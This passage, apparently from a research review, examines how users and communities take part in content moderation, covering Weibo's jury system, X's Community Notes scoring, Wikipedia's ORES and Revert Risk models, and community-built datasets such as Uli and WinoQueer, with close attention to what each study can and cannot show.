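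That case is strongest where people disagree about values and are all burdened about equally by the decisions. It is much weaker where most of the mistakes affect one group and most of the approval comes from everyone else. If a popular jury keeps removing a minority's harmless posts, its popularity makes the problem harder to fix, because people who complain appear to be challenging a fair process.

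A platform could even gain acceptance without involving anyone. Pan's expert panel did not exist, and its supposed decisions were random, but attributing decisions to it raised their perceived legitimacy. Similarly, another practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* remarked that efforts to make moderation work better are "often orthogonal" to efforts to change how people see it. A company that announced a panel and ignored its advice might see its survey scores rise, at least until users found out. A rise in perceived legitimacy therefore doesn't rule out that the consultation was only for show.

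Relying on survey scores could also discourage platforms from correcting mistakes. The result on appeals in the TikTok experiment would give a company that cared only about its scores a reason to make appeals less visible to people who disagree with a decision, even though they are the most likely to report a wrongful removal. A company that also tracked over-removal and under-removal for each group could see the mistakes that hiding appeals had left uncorrected.

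## Platforms where users decide cases: Weibo juries and Community Notes

Most juries in survey experiments are imaginary, but Weibo and X have let users decide real cases. From 2012 to 2014, volunteer juries on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, ruled on reported posts, and a weaker version of the system returned in 2021. On X, volunteers write notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers vote on which notes the public sees. Both companies published many of the votes, so researchers can study what users decided.

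### A court on Weibo

In May 2012 Weibo worked with outside experts to draft a convention for its users, and set up juries modelled on those in common-law courts. Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, collected about eleven million cases from the site's public archive, covering 2012 to 2021. Jurors had to be adults with verified real names and accounts with more than 100 posts and 50 followers.

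1. A user reports a post and picks a category, such as verbal abuse or plagiarism. The accused user can write a defence.
2. Weibo judges the case itself, sends it to a jury, dismisses it with a reason, or leaves it unanswered.
3. If the case goes to a jury, Weibo draws several jurors at random. They have 24 hours to vote independently and write down their reasons. Ordinary users hear most cases, while verified experts hear appeals and cases about misinformation.
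4. Weibo sets the penalty, usually a deduction from the user's credit points.

Weibo promised to obey the verdicts, so jurors had real power over the cases they received, but they received few. Weibo sent juries 2.3% of all the cases in the archive, and 11.9% of those from 2012 to 2014, when the juries were active. It left 56% of all cases unanswered, and nearly all of these were complaints about spam.

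Weibo also decided which kinds of disputes juries heard. In the first year, it mainly sent them plagiarism cases and was willing to ask for their help with misinformation. By late 2013, it mostly sent them personal quarrels. Over the whole period, verbal abuse made up 65% of jury verdicts, harassment 33% and misinformation 0.1%. Juries never saw posts that Chinese censorship required Weibo to delete immediately.

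Many of the cases that juries heard were easy. Jurors were unanimous in about a third of them, and only 101 of those unanimous verdicts favoured the accused. Weibo was more likely to send a case to a jury when more people had complained. Excluding unanswered cases, juries heard 2.3% of those with one accuser and 37.8% of those with more than three. Zhao and Hu suggest that Weibo sent even easy cases to juries because it wanted other users' votes to back decisions that might cause resentment.

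That motive would not make the juries a mere show of consultation, because a jury could rule against the accuser. Juries did so about 11,300 times, or in 4.4% of their verdicts. Weibo might also have cleared some of the accused users in those cases.

The people who filed reports also influenced what juries saw. Zhao and Hu identified 22,014 frequent reporters who filed, on average, at least three reports against each account they targeted. Weibo sent 7.5% of these users' reports to juries, compared with 1.7% for frequent reporters who spread their complaints across many accounts. Zhao and Hu suspect that the first group were pursuing feuds or using reports to attack others. Some probably were, but someone reporting a persistent harasser would produce the same pattern.

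### Were juries more lenient than the company?

Accused users won more often before juries than before Weibo.

| Accusation | Accused won when Weibo judged | Accused won when a jury judged |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal abuse | 0.23% | 2.70% |
| Harassment | 2.84% | 7.40% |
| Plagiarism | 4.01% | 7.26% |
| Misinformation | 0.10% | 9.84% |

These figures don't show that juries were more lenient, because Weibo chose which cases to send them. Suppose Weibo and the juries had identical standards, and both cleared the accused in 10% of doubtful cases and 0.1% of clear ones. If 2% of the cases Weibo kept were doubtful, compared with 26% of those it sent to juries, Weibo would clear the accused in 0.3% of its cases and juries in 2.7% of theirs. That is close to the actual gap for verbal abuse.

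The table also leaves out dismissed reports. Weibo dismissed about 85% of the harassment reports it reviewed and about a third of the verbal abuse reports. A dismissal lets the accused off, as a verdict in their favour does. Because Weibo threw out weak reports first, accusers nearly always won the cases that remained.

In Zhao and Hu's regression, by contrast, juries were more likely than Weibo to side with the accuser in cases of verbal abuse, harassment, plagiarism and misinformation. The regression adjusts for case category and for whether software from the Chinese technology company Baidu rated the post harmful.

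The regression appears to count dismissals as losses for the accuser. Its coefficients imply that when Baidu's software found nothing harmful in a post, someone alleging harassment had an 18% chance of winning if Weibo handled the case and a 91% chance if a jury did. But according to the table, accusers won about 97% of the harassment cases that Weibo judged. The 18% and 97% figures can both be right only if the 18% includes the reports that Weibo dismissed.

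Weibo looks harsh in the table because the table leaves out the reports it dismissed. The regression has a different problem: juries never received the weak reports, which makes them look harsh. We can't tell from either comparison what a jury would have done with the cases Weibo kept. Weibo could have found out by sending a random sample of reports to juries before deciding any of them itself.

### Jurors lose interest

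More than 76,000 people served as jurors, and half of them voted nine times or fewer. Jurors sided with the accuser in 84.5% of their votes. Zhao and Hu used jurors' written reasons to estimate their effort, assuming that an unusual reason takes more work than a stock phrase such as "Decide.", which appeared more than 1.2 million times.

Jurors' written reasons became less distinctive over time, and new jurors started out less engaged than earlier ones had. By 2013, a growing number of jurors entered only a blank space or a punctuation mark. Accusers also won a larger share of cases over the same period, which suggests that tired jurors were approving reports without much thought. But Weibo was also sending juries far more cases of verbal abuse by then. If those cases were simpler and more alike, even conscientious jurors would have written repetitive reasons and sided with accusers more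 often.

Weibo suspended the system in 2014 without a clear explanation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was gaining power at the time, and Zhao and Hu speculate that tighter regulation was the cause. In 2017 Weibo began rewriting its convention, which had described users as partners, to emphasize their obligations more.

When Weibo revived the juries in 2021, it told members to "accept the unified management and instructions from Weibo". Ordinary members still vote on disputes, now with hundreds on a case, but the expert committee only advises. Guan and Shang (2026) report in *Constructing Gender Antagonism* that Weibo chooses the cases, decides the penalty when a majority finds a violation, and publishes only 3 to 10 cases a month. They found 269 published cases from 2021 to 2025, while Wang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Boundaries of Speech in the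 Community's Eye*, gathered 8,654 posts that members of the revived system had voted on.

### Women before Weibo's juries

Research on gender comes closest to showing how Weibo's juries treated a particular group. Zhao and Hobbs (2025), in *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation*, used the random selection of jurors between 2012 and 2014. Two people accused of similar offences could face a strict or a lenient jury by chance, so any later difference in their behaviour is more likely to come from the votes than from differences between the people themselves.

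On average, condemnation by a jury led users to post far fewer offensive terms, but only briefly. Zhao and Hobbs found no such effect among women, whose juries were largely male. They link this to earlier research in which people paid little attention to sanctions from outside their own group. If they are right, a jury that includes few members of a community will have trouble changing that community's behaviour, even when its verdicts are fair. But the study could not test whether women would have responded more to a jury of women. It compared strict juries with lenient ones, so it also doesn't show whether a jury's verdict works better than the company's.

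Guan and Shang examined the revived juries' verdicts from what they describe as a feminist standpoint. Of the 269 published cases, 83 concerned gender, and the rulings on these were mixed. In one case, a user reacting to news that a man had cheated on his pregnant girlfriend compared good men to ghosts, which everyone believes in and nobody has seen. The jury found a violation by 333 votes to 173. In another, a user asked why the law treats violence as less serious when it happens within a family, and 92% of 438 voters saw no harm in the post.

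Guan and Shang consider some of the rulings misogynistic, but the jury in the first case may have been applying a rule against insulting a whole sex. Separate vote totals for male and female jurors would show whether women judged these posts differently and were outvoted.

Gender cases in Weibo's published reports fell from 29 of 55 in 2022 to 5 of 56 in 2025. Yet in 2025 Weibo removed about 640,000 posts for "inciting gender antagonism", a category that Guan and Shang argue it uses against criticism of traditional gender roles. Weibo may have sent juries fewer gender disputes or published fewer of the results. Either way, users' votes could have affected only a tiny part of what women were allowed to say about gender.

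### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, which X launched as Birdwatch in January 2021, adds notes below posts to correct them or supply missing context, but doesn't remove the posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record.

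1. New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They gain points when a rating matches the note's eventual status and lose points when it doesn't. At five points they may write notes.
2. A contributor picks any post and writes a note. Ordinary users can also request one.
3. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".
4. Software scores the note. In X's words, the public sees it if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful. Otherwise only contributors can see it.

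The software has to work out who holds different points of view, since nobody tells it. It looks at past ratings and places contributors who tend to agree near one another on a scale. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the model, in which the rating that contributor *u* gives note *n* is approximately

*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *h*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *g*ₙ.

Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The constant μ is a baseline for all ratings, and *h*ᵤ is how generously the contributor rates overall. The contributor's position on the scale is *f*ᵤ, and the note's is *g*ₙ. The product of these two positions is large when a contributor likes a note because it suits their side. The note's remaining appeal, after allowing for sides, is *i*ₙ. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for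 extreme values, and X shows notes whose *i*ₙ is at least 0.40. X has since refined this basic model.

As a small example, suppose the contributors fall into two camps, with *f* = 1 in camp A and *f* = −1 in camp B. Suppose also that μ is 0.3, every *h*ᵤ is zero, and there is no penalty. The best-fitting *i*ₙ is then the average of the two camps' mean ratings, minus 0.3.

| Note | "Helpful" in camp A | "Helpful" in camp B | All contributors | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
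|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.20 | No |
| Second | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Third | 8 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 77% | 0.40 | Yes |

The first note has the most support overall but stays hidden because all of that support comes from one camp. Each camp counts equally here, no matter how few of its members vote. The third note just reaches the threshold even though most of camp B rejected it, so the rule does not require a majority in both camps.

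### Do notes slow the spread of false posts?

Community Notes reduce the spread of posts when they appear in time. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that had received notes with a weighted mix of similar posts that had not. According to a review by Mohammadi and colleagues, posts spread less widely and through shorter chains of sharing after receiving notes. In an experiment described in the same review, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%.

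Most proposed notes appear too late or never appear. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) reports that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, after an average of 26 hours. Another study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found an average delay of 15 hours, when a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halved the remaining spread, it would prevent only about a tenth of the post's total spread.

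The review also covers a study in which replies to posts became 13% angrier after a note appeared. Some of that anger may be directed at people who spread falsehoods, and the targets of those falsehoods might welcome it. None of these results is broken down by the group a post harmed, so they don't show which communities benefit.

### Who contributes

About 1.3 million people had rated at least one Community Note by December 2025. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of them had supplied about 80% of the 184 million ratings. The most active contributors also returned to notes on the same authors' posts far more often than if they had picked posts at random.

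Nudo and colleagues then estimated contributors' politics from how they rated notes on posts by known Democrats and Republicans. Contributors as a whole leaned very slightly Democratic. The most active tenth leaned Republican and were more sharply divided into two camps than the rest. Because these estimates are based on ratings, someone who honestly finds more errors in one party's posts would also look partisan.

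X publishes its scoring code along with the ratings, so Nudo and colleagues could rerun the system without its most active contributors. Removing ten people hid 4,587 (3%) of the 152,565 notes that would otherwise have been shown. Removing 10,000 people, less than 1% of contributors, changed the results much more. Some notes are so close to the threshold that losing almost any ratings would hide them. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect comes from who these people are rather than how many ratings they submit.

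A busy minority can have this influence without organising, but some people do organise. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note on one of his posts as unhelpful. The note was public, but lost that status about a day later. The timing suggests the appeal had an effect, though other contributors may have turned against the note on their own. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

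The public Community Notes data don't record contributors' race, religion or sexuality, so nobody can use them to tell whether the people who face the most abuse on X take part in proportion to their numbers.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Birdwatch originally showed a note when at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to the agreement rule and told contributors in a banner. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch.

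The estimated positions of contributors and notes became less sharply divided into two camps. This was also true among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the change. The share of interactions between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%, but these negative interactions followed party lines less closely than before.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that people may have given more negative ratings because these were an easy way to earn points for matching the final result. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, the points system began in September 2022, the last month Bertani and colleagues studied.

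Fewer notes also received a verdict under the agreement rule, and more stayed hidden for lack of consensus. It is uncertain whether the notes selected under it were better. Ten independent evaluators scored notes from after the switch higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation, since the platform and its contributors were changing in other ways too.

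### Rewarding agreement with the outcome

The points system gave contributors a reason to predict the result instead of giving their own opinion. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the temptation with a simple model:

reported rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome,

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for more controversial notes. Someone who thinks a note deserves 1 but expects the system to settle on 0 would report 0.6 if ρ is 0.6, and 0.2 if ρ is 0.2.

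Ratings changed in the way this model predicts. Among 1,202 contributors who were active before and after the points system began, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note suited their side fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Members of the smaller camp moved towards the larger one and turned away from controversial notes more than other contributors did. "Minority" in this study means the smaller camp of opinion on X, which may include few members of any social minority.

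Alimohammadi and colleagues also compared posts on controversial subjects, such as national politics and public health, with posts on other subjects. The table gives the percentage of posts whose first note was eventually shown.

| Subject | Before October 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Other | 6.2% | 19.9% |

Notes on controversial subjects therefore became more likely to appear, but the increase was larger for notes on other subjects. In the twelve weeks after the change, the gap widened by about 9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 16 points.

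The points system may not be the only cause. The company relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, which raised both figures and may have favoured notes that nobody strongly objected to. Elon Musk also bought the company in late October 2022, which could have affected who contributed and what they argued about. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and say it doesn't identify the mechanism.

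Alimohammadi and colleagues' results also make Bertani's harder to interpret. Both studies found that contributors' estimated positions moved closer together after changes to the system, though the changes were different. Bertani and colleagues take this as a decline in polarisation, while Alimohammadi and colleagues suspect that people were hiding their disagreement. Researchers can't tell which happened from ratings alone, because a contributor who has been persuaded gives the same rating as one who has given in. To find out, they could ask contributors for private ratings that earn no points and compare these with the public ones.

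Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their viewpoint and how generously they rate. A consistent dissenter would keep their influence. In tests on past data, this reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%. But a person who approves every note from their own side is also predictable, so the new weights might favor rigid partisans as well as thoughtful dissenters.

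### Harms that mainly a minority recognises

None of these studies examines notes on posts that harm a particular community, so the following is an inference from the scoring model. Suppose a post contains a phrase that sounds harmless to most people but is a coded insult to a religious minority, and a contributor writes a note explaining it. The minority makes up 13% of each camp in the earlier example, and all its members find the note helpful.

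If half of the other contributors agree, each camp's mean rating is 0.565 and *i*ₙ is 0.265, so the note stays hidden. It would need support from about 66% of them to appear. The minority can't block an unwelcome note either. Even if every member objects to a note that casts doubt on someone's account of discrimination, the note will appear once about 81% of the other contributors find it helpful.

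The result changes if the minority forms its own camp. The software would then hide any note that fewer than 40% of the minority found helpful, even if everyone else wanted it. This would protect the minority's posts from hostile notes, but a note the minority wanted would still need 40% support from the other camp. The basic model has only one scale, which tends to follow the largest division among contributors. On X that division seems to be political, so a community split between left and right, or too small to affect the scale, would not get this protection.

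When contributors fail to agree on a note, the post always stays up without one. This protects a community whose own posts attract hostile notes, but it leads to under-labelling when a community is the subject of false rumours. There is some indirect evidence of this under-labelling. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election were never shown to the public. If accurate notes fail when two large camps disagree, those that depend on a small community's knowledge may well fail too.

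Community Notes also works poorly against plain abuse. A note can explain a coded phrase or correct a false statistic about immigrants, but it can't do much about an obvious slur, and the person attacked still sees the post.

### Who chooses the cases and who counts the votes

Users make real decisions in both systems, but the companies keep different kinds of control.

| | Weibo juries, 2012 to 2014 | Community Notes |
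|---|---|---|
| Who picks the cases | Weibo, from users' reports | Contributors |
| Who votes | Jurors drawn at random | Any contributor who chooses to |
| What the result does | Leads to a penalty that Weibo sets | Shows or hides a note; the post stays up |
| Who can change the rules | Weibo | X |

Under Weibo's random draw, the Telegram channel owner's subscribers could not have chosen to sit on his case. But the company could keep any subject away from the jurors, and by late 2013 it had largely done so with misinformation. X's contributors can take up any post, including one by the platform's owner, but the people who rate a note are those who care enough to do so. A platform could combine the strengths of both systems by letting users nominate posts and then asking randomly chosen contributors to rate the notes. A small community would still be outvoted unless the platform also gave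 it more places among the raters or counted the ratings differently.

Weibo and X each set their own rule for counting users' judgments. X replaced its first rule with the agreement rule in February 2022, informing contributors of the change but not putting it to a vote. Seven months later, it began to reward contributors for matching the result. Meta has since launched its own version of community notes and is now making the same choices about who may rate and how to count ratings. Its Oversight Board has offered advice on the program.

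X's openness, unlike Weibo's archive, lets outsiders recount the same ratings under another rule and see which notes would have appeared. Nudo and colleagues did this when they removed the busiest contributors. Members of a community could list posts that spread falsehoods about them and judge which proposed notes were accurate. Researchers could then count how many of the accurate notes each rule would have shown, and how many hostile notes it would have attached to the community's own posts. But the recount would hold everyone's ratings fixed, and the points system suggests that contributors rate differently when the rules change.

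## Rules and tools built with particular communities

X's contributors decide which notes appear, but only X can change how it counts their ratings. Wikipedia's volunteers have more control. In each language edition, they set many of the rules, remove bad edits, and can block software that makes too many mistakes. Wikipedia volunteers and activists in South Asia who face online abuse have also helped build moderation tools.

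Reports on such projects often don't distinguish between three possible results: participants raise a problem the builders had missed, the builders change the tool or dataset, and the system that handles live posts then makes different decisions. Researchers seldom measure whether those decisions change.

### Teaching software what counts as damage

English Wikipedia gets about 142,000 edits a day, which go live without review. Volunteers called patrollers look for harmful edits and revert (undo) them. To help patrollers, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns the servers, built a service that scored each edit by how likely it was to be damaging. In *ORES*, Halfaker and Geiger (2019) describe how volunteers shaped the service. They could request a model for their language, define what it should predict, label edits to train it and report its mistakes. Foundation staff approved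 each request and could withdraw any model, but anyone could use the scores.

After the team released a model for the Italian edition, a volunteer set up a page where patrollers could list its errors. Within hours, patrollers noticed that the model misjudged corrections to the verb "to have". It treated "ha" as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in other languages, but in Italian "ha" means "has". The engineers removed "ha" from the Italian list and released a new model. Halfaker and Geiger report "clear improvements" but give no error rates.

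Users also reported that ORES was biased against people who edit without an account. To check, the engineers rescored a set of edits as though unregistered or new editors had made all of them. One type of model then flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while a newer type could still tell good edits from bad. The engineers used this finding to reduce the bias, but TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, found that the models in use that December still overestimated damage by unregistered editors.

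On Spanish Wikipedia, volunteers also controlled the threshold. One of them programmed PatruBOT to revert any edit that scored above a certain level, which was far too low. Other editors audited its reverts and agreed that it made too many mistakes, and an administrator blocked it. In 2018 a bot with a higher threshold replaced it. The editors could make this trade-off between catching more bad edits and reverting fewer good ones without asking the Foundation. Blocking the bot clearly changed live decisions, though nobody reported how the number of wrongful reverts changed.

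### What the scores did to live decisions

TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how ORES affected patrollers on 23 Wikipedias. The page that lists recent changes flags an edit when its ORES score passes a threshold, so two nearly identical edits can be treated differently if their scores fall on opposite sides of it. At the lowest threshold on English Wikipedia, a flag raised the chance of a revert from about 5.6% to 17%. The effect varied with who made the edit.

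| Editor | Reverted without a flag | Reverted with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| No user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Has a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags can make moderation fairer to unregistered editors, since the gap between them and registered editors fell from 8.9 to 4.9 percentage points. But it fell only because patrollers reverted many more edits by registered editors, and they also reverted more by unregistered editors. The gap between people with and without a user page, where editors introduce themselves, grew from 1.6 to 10.7 points.

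The experiment shows the effect of flags but doesn't isolate the effect of involving volunteers. A model built without volunteers' labels might have had the same effect. Testing that would require comparing ORES with such a model, which Wikimedia has since built.

### A test set that reversed the ranking

Wikimedia developed the Revert Risk model to replace ORES and trained it on which edits people had reverted instead of on volunteers' labels. Its developers reported that it beat ORES in almost all scenarios when they scored the models against past reverts.

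*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) got the opposite result with a test set made by patrollers. Twelve editors picked edits during their normal work, labelled them, discussed disagreements and settled on a shared label for each. On the resulting 757 edits, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Revert Risk more often flagged harmless edits, probably because people revert edits for many reasons besides damage. In one case, it flagged an editor's removal of vandalism that the vandal kept putting back.

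The editors had real power over the dataset. An argument about whether adding too many links damages an article led them to rewrite the definitions they had been given, so that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse does not count as damaging. They also excluded edits that only administrators could see and added a warning that the data did not represent Wikipedia as a whole.

That warning matters for the comparison between the models. By a rough calculation, the gap of 0.05 is larger than chance alone would usually produce with 757 edits, but a different selection of edits might still favour Revert Risk. ORES also had an advantage because it was trained on labels of damage, the same thing the test measured. Halfaker, who led the development of ORES, was also on the Wikibench team. The result may still be right, but a second group of editors should repeat the test with randomly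 chosen edits.

The study gave the 12 editors no say in which model Wikimedia would use, and Wikimedia has continued to expand Revert Risk. One reason, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, a public task record, is that it works in languages that have no ORES models. A later plan on Phabricator was to deploy it to more editions in those languages. A somewhat worse model may be better than none for a small edition that has nobody to label thousands of edits.

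### How far members agree with moderators

Wikipedia's editors can undo a moderator's revert, and how often they do so is a rough measure of disagreement. TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimate that about 3% of reverts of unregistered editors' edits on English Wikipedia were later undone, for edits with scores near the two higher thresholds. Flags lowered the figure slightly, from 3.3% to 2.9% at the highest threshold. Wikimedia staff have proposed a similar count to approximate the error rate of an existing bot. On Wikimedia Phabricator, they put the rate for Automoderator, a newer tool that reverts edits automatically, at about 1%.

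Members may disagree with moderators even when few reverts are undone. Somebody has to notice a wrongful revert and care enough to reverse it, and a newcomer whose edit was reverted may leave instead.

For Wikibench, Kuo and colleagues had the 12 editors relabel 90 edits that a single volunteer had once labelled for ORES. The group disagreed with the volunteer about whether the edit was damaging in 27 cases. Five other editors then discussed the disputed edits without seeing the earlier labels, and they agreed with the group more often than with the volunteer. If those 90 edits are typical of the ones volunteers label, one member's judgment differs from the group's about 30% of the time. The rate is probably lower for live reverts, since many of them deal with obvious vandalism, but it could still be well above 3%.

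On Reddit, volunteer moderators helped design AppealMod, a tool for handling banned users' appeals. They wanted to make every decision themselves but spend less time on insincere appeals, so the tool asks users for more information before a moderator sees the case. In a four-month randomised experiment in a community of more than 29 million users, moderators had to view only 30% of initial appeals and fewer than 10% of the abusive ones. They granted about as many appeals as without the tool.

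This is unusually strong evidence that people who run their own space can improve a tool they use. But the designers worked with moderators, while the extra work fell on banned users. A similar number of successful appeals doesn't mean the same kinds of people succeeded. A wrongly banned user might give up because the questions were in a second language, while a persistent troublemaker might answer them all. Comparing the merits of abandoned and completed appeals would show whether this happened.

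### An effective tool that editors resisted

FlaggedRevs holds back edits from people who are not yet trusted until a reviewer approves the edits. Developers at Wikimedia Deutschland, a non-profit, built it, and German Wikipedia adopted it in 2008. After a year's trial, members voted 905 to 362 to keep it. Eventually 25 language editions used it, and each could choose whose edits needed approval.

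In a study of 17 large Wikipedias, Tran and colleagues found that FlaggedRevs, a system that holds edits for review before publication, was very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of public view. They also found some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts from contributing, but its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

Many editors opposed it anyway. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation*, they objected that it created a class of reviewers with power over everyone else, and that new contributors would lose the satisfaction of seeing their edits appear at once. Others complained that reviewers had no clear standard for approving an edit. English Wikipedia limited the system to heavily vandalised articles. After years of argument, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped deploying it to new editions in 2017.

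Administrators of Hungarian Wikipedia switched FlaggedRevs off for a time in 2017 to see whether more new editors would stay, and noticed no difference. That weakens the claim that it drove newcomers away, but it doesn't address the objection that an encyclopedia anyone can edit shouldn't have a class of gatekeepers, whatever the effect on vandalism. The rule changed because editors objected, and readers of the affected articles probably saw more vandalism as a result. Whether that was a good outcome depends on how much one values open editing.

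The vote also couldn't include people who had not yet joined, although their edits were the most likely to be held back. Established members spoke up for newcomers, but they were guessing what newcomers would want.

### Abuse as its targets define it

The Uli project in India began with people who had been targets of abuse. Uli is a browser tool that can hide abusive posts from the person who installs it. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes discussions with more than 30 activists and researchers before the team collected any labels. The participants wanted the tool to catch abuse that platforms leave up because it breaks no rule, and they didn't mind if it sometimes hid posts that weren't abusive.

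That choice is reasonable for a filter that affects only its user. A platform that trained its own classifier on the same labels would remove those posts for everyone, so it would need to ask the community a different question.

Twenty activists and researchers then began labelling tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, and 16 finished. During training, pairs of labellers disagreed because they had imagined different targets for the same tweet. The team therefore split its main question in two, so that labellers judged whether a tweet was gendered abuse if it was aimed at someone of a marginalised gender, and whether it was still gendered abuse if it wasn't. For 6,058 of about 23,000 tweets, at least one labeller answered the two questions differently, so a single label would have lost that distinction.

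A language model trained on the Uli data had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the language and the question. Arora and colleagues didn't train a matching model on outsiders' labels, so these scores can't show whether the activists' labels were better. They cite a 2016 study of English tweets in which systems trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels. About four in five Uli tweets had only one labeller, so most of the labels each reflect one person's opinion.

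Researchers have also used the labels outside the tool, to build classifiers for a contest that Arora and Prabhakar (2024) describe in *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*. Their description lists the two questions in the opposite order from the original paper. Unless the organisers also reordered the data, a team that relied on the label numbers could have trained its model on the wrong question. There are no published error rates for Uli itself in everyday use.

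### From a survey or workshop to a system

Communities can also contribute without labelling anything. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) is based on stereotypes that 295 LGBTQ+ people said had harmed them. The researchers turned these into 45,540 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A language model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people, so an unbiased model would score 50.

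Most of the models tested showed considerable bias. Further training on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics reduced it more than training on news articles did, which Felkner and colleagues attribute to community members having written the tweets. But tweets also differ from news in style and vocabulary, and the researchers found them by hashtag without checking who wrote them. None of the writers had agreed to help improve a model. The survey produced the test, which measures harms that respondents named. The test doesn't show whether a model would wrongly remove LGBTQ+ people's posts. The models, such as BERT and GPT-2, are also now very old.

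For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine workshops with 33 people from three groups that moderation had harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Participants proposed ways to add representation, improve communication and treat users with more compassion. The study ended with these proposals, so it provides no evidence about their effect on a platform.

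Vaccaro and colleagues also describe a case in which public pressure changed moderation without a workshop. Facebook's software had suspended Native American users whose surnames, such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes, it wrongly flagged as fake. Appeals restored individual accounts but did not change the software. Facebook changed its process only after users went to the press.

### Which projects reached live decisions

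| Project | What changed in the tool, data or rule | Effect on live decisions |
|---|---|---|
| ORES, Italian edition | Word list corrected | Improvement reported without figures |
| PatruBOT | Bot replaced by one with a higher threshold | Reverts by the first bot stopped |
| Wikibench | New definitions and test set | None reported |
| AppealMod | New appeals process | Far fewer appeals reviewed, about as many granted |
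| FlaggedRevs | Use scaled back or halted | More edits published without prior review |
| Uli | Broader definition of abuse, new dataset | Not measured |
| WinoQueer | New bias test | Not tested on moderation |
| Vaccaro's workshops | Nothing | None |

The projects that affected live decisions were all in spaces that volunteers already moderated. Volunteers who can block a bot don't need to persuade a company first. The pattern could also reflect what gets published. Wikipedia keeps its debates in public archives, so researchers could reconstruct the decline of FlaggedRevs, while a company that abandons a project with a community has little reason to write about it.

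People who built these rules and tools also wrote many of the accounts of them. Halfaker, for example, is an author of the ORES paper, the flagging study and the Wikibench paper. Independent accounts don't always measure results. For *Shifting platform governance*, Shang (2025) joined a user panel on the Chinese video site Bilibili and judged 242 cases. Shang explains how the panels work but doesn't compare moderation before and after they began.

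### Costs, and billions of posts

Participation takes time, and work on abuse can be distressing. Uli's participants described fatigue, panic and anxiety from online harassment, and they then had to read more of it to label posts. The team paid them by the number of posts and let them stop at any time. Of the 96 people who answered Vaccaro's first survey, 30 were eligible but couldn't be scheduled or didn't attend. People with little spare time may be missing from all these projects, even though abuse or wrongful removals may harm them just as much.

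A platform with billions of posts would need a community to judge only a small sample of them. To estimate a wrongful-removal rate of about 6% to within two percentage points, it would need roughly 540 randomly chosen permitted posts, however many it hosted. Wikibench offered each of its 12 editors $150, or about $2.40 per edit, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a test set of 540 posts would cost about $1,300. Separate sets for 50 communities in each of 40 languages would cost about $2.6 million, which a large company could afford.

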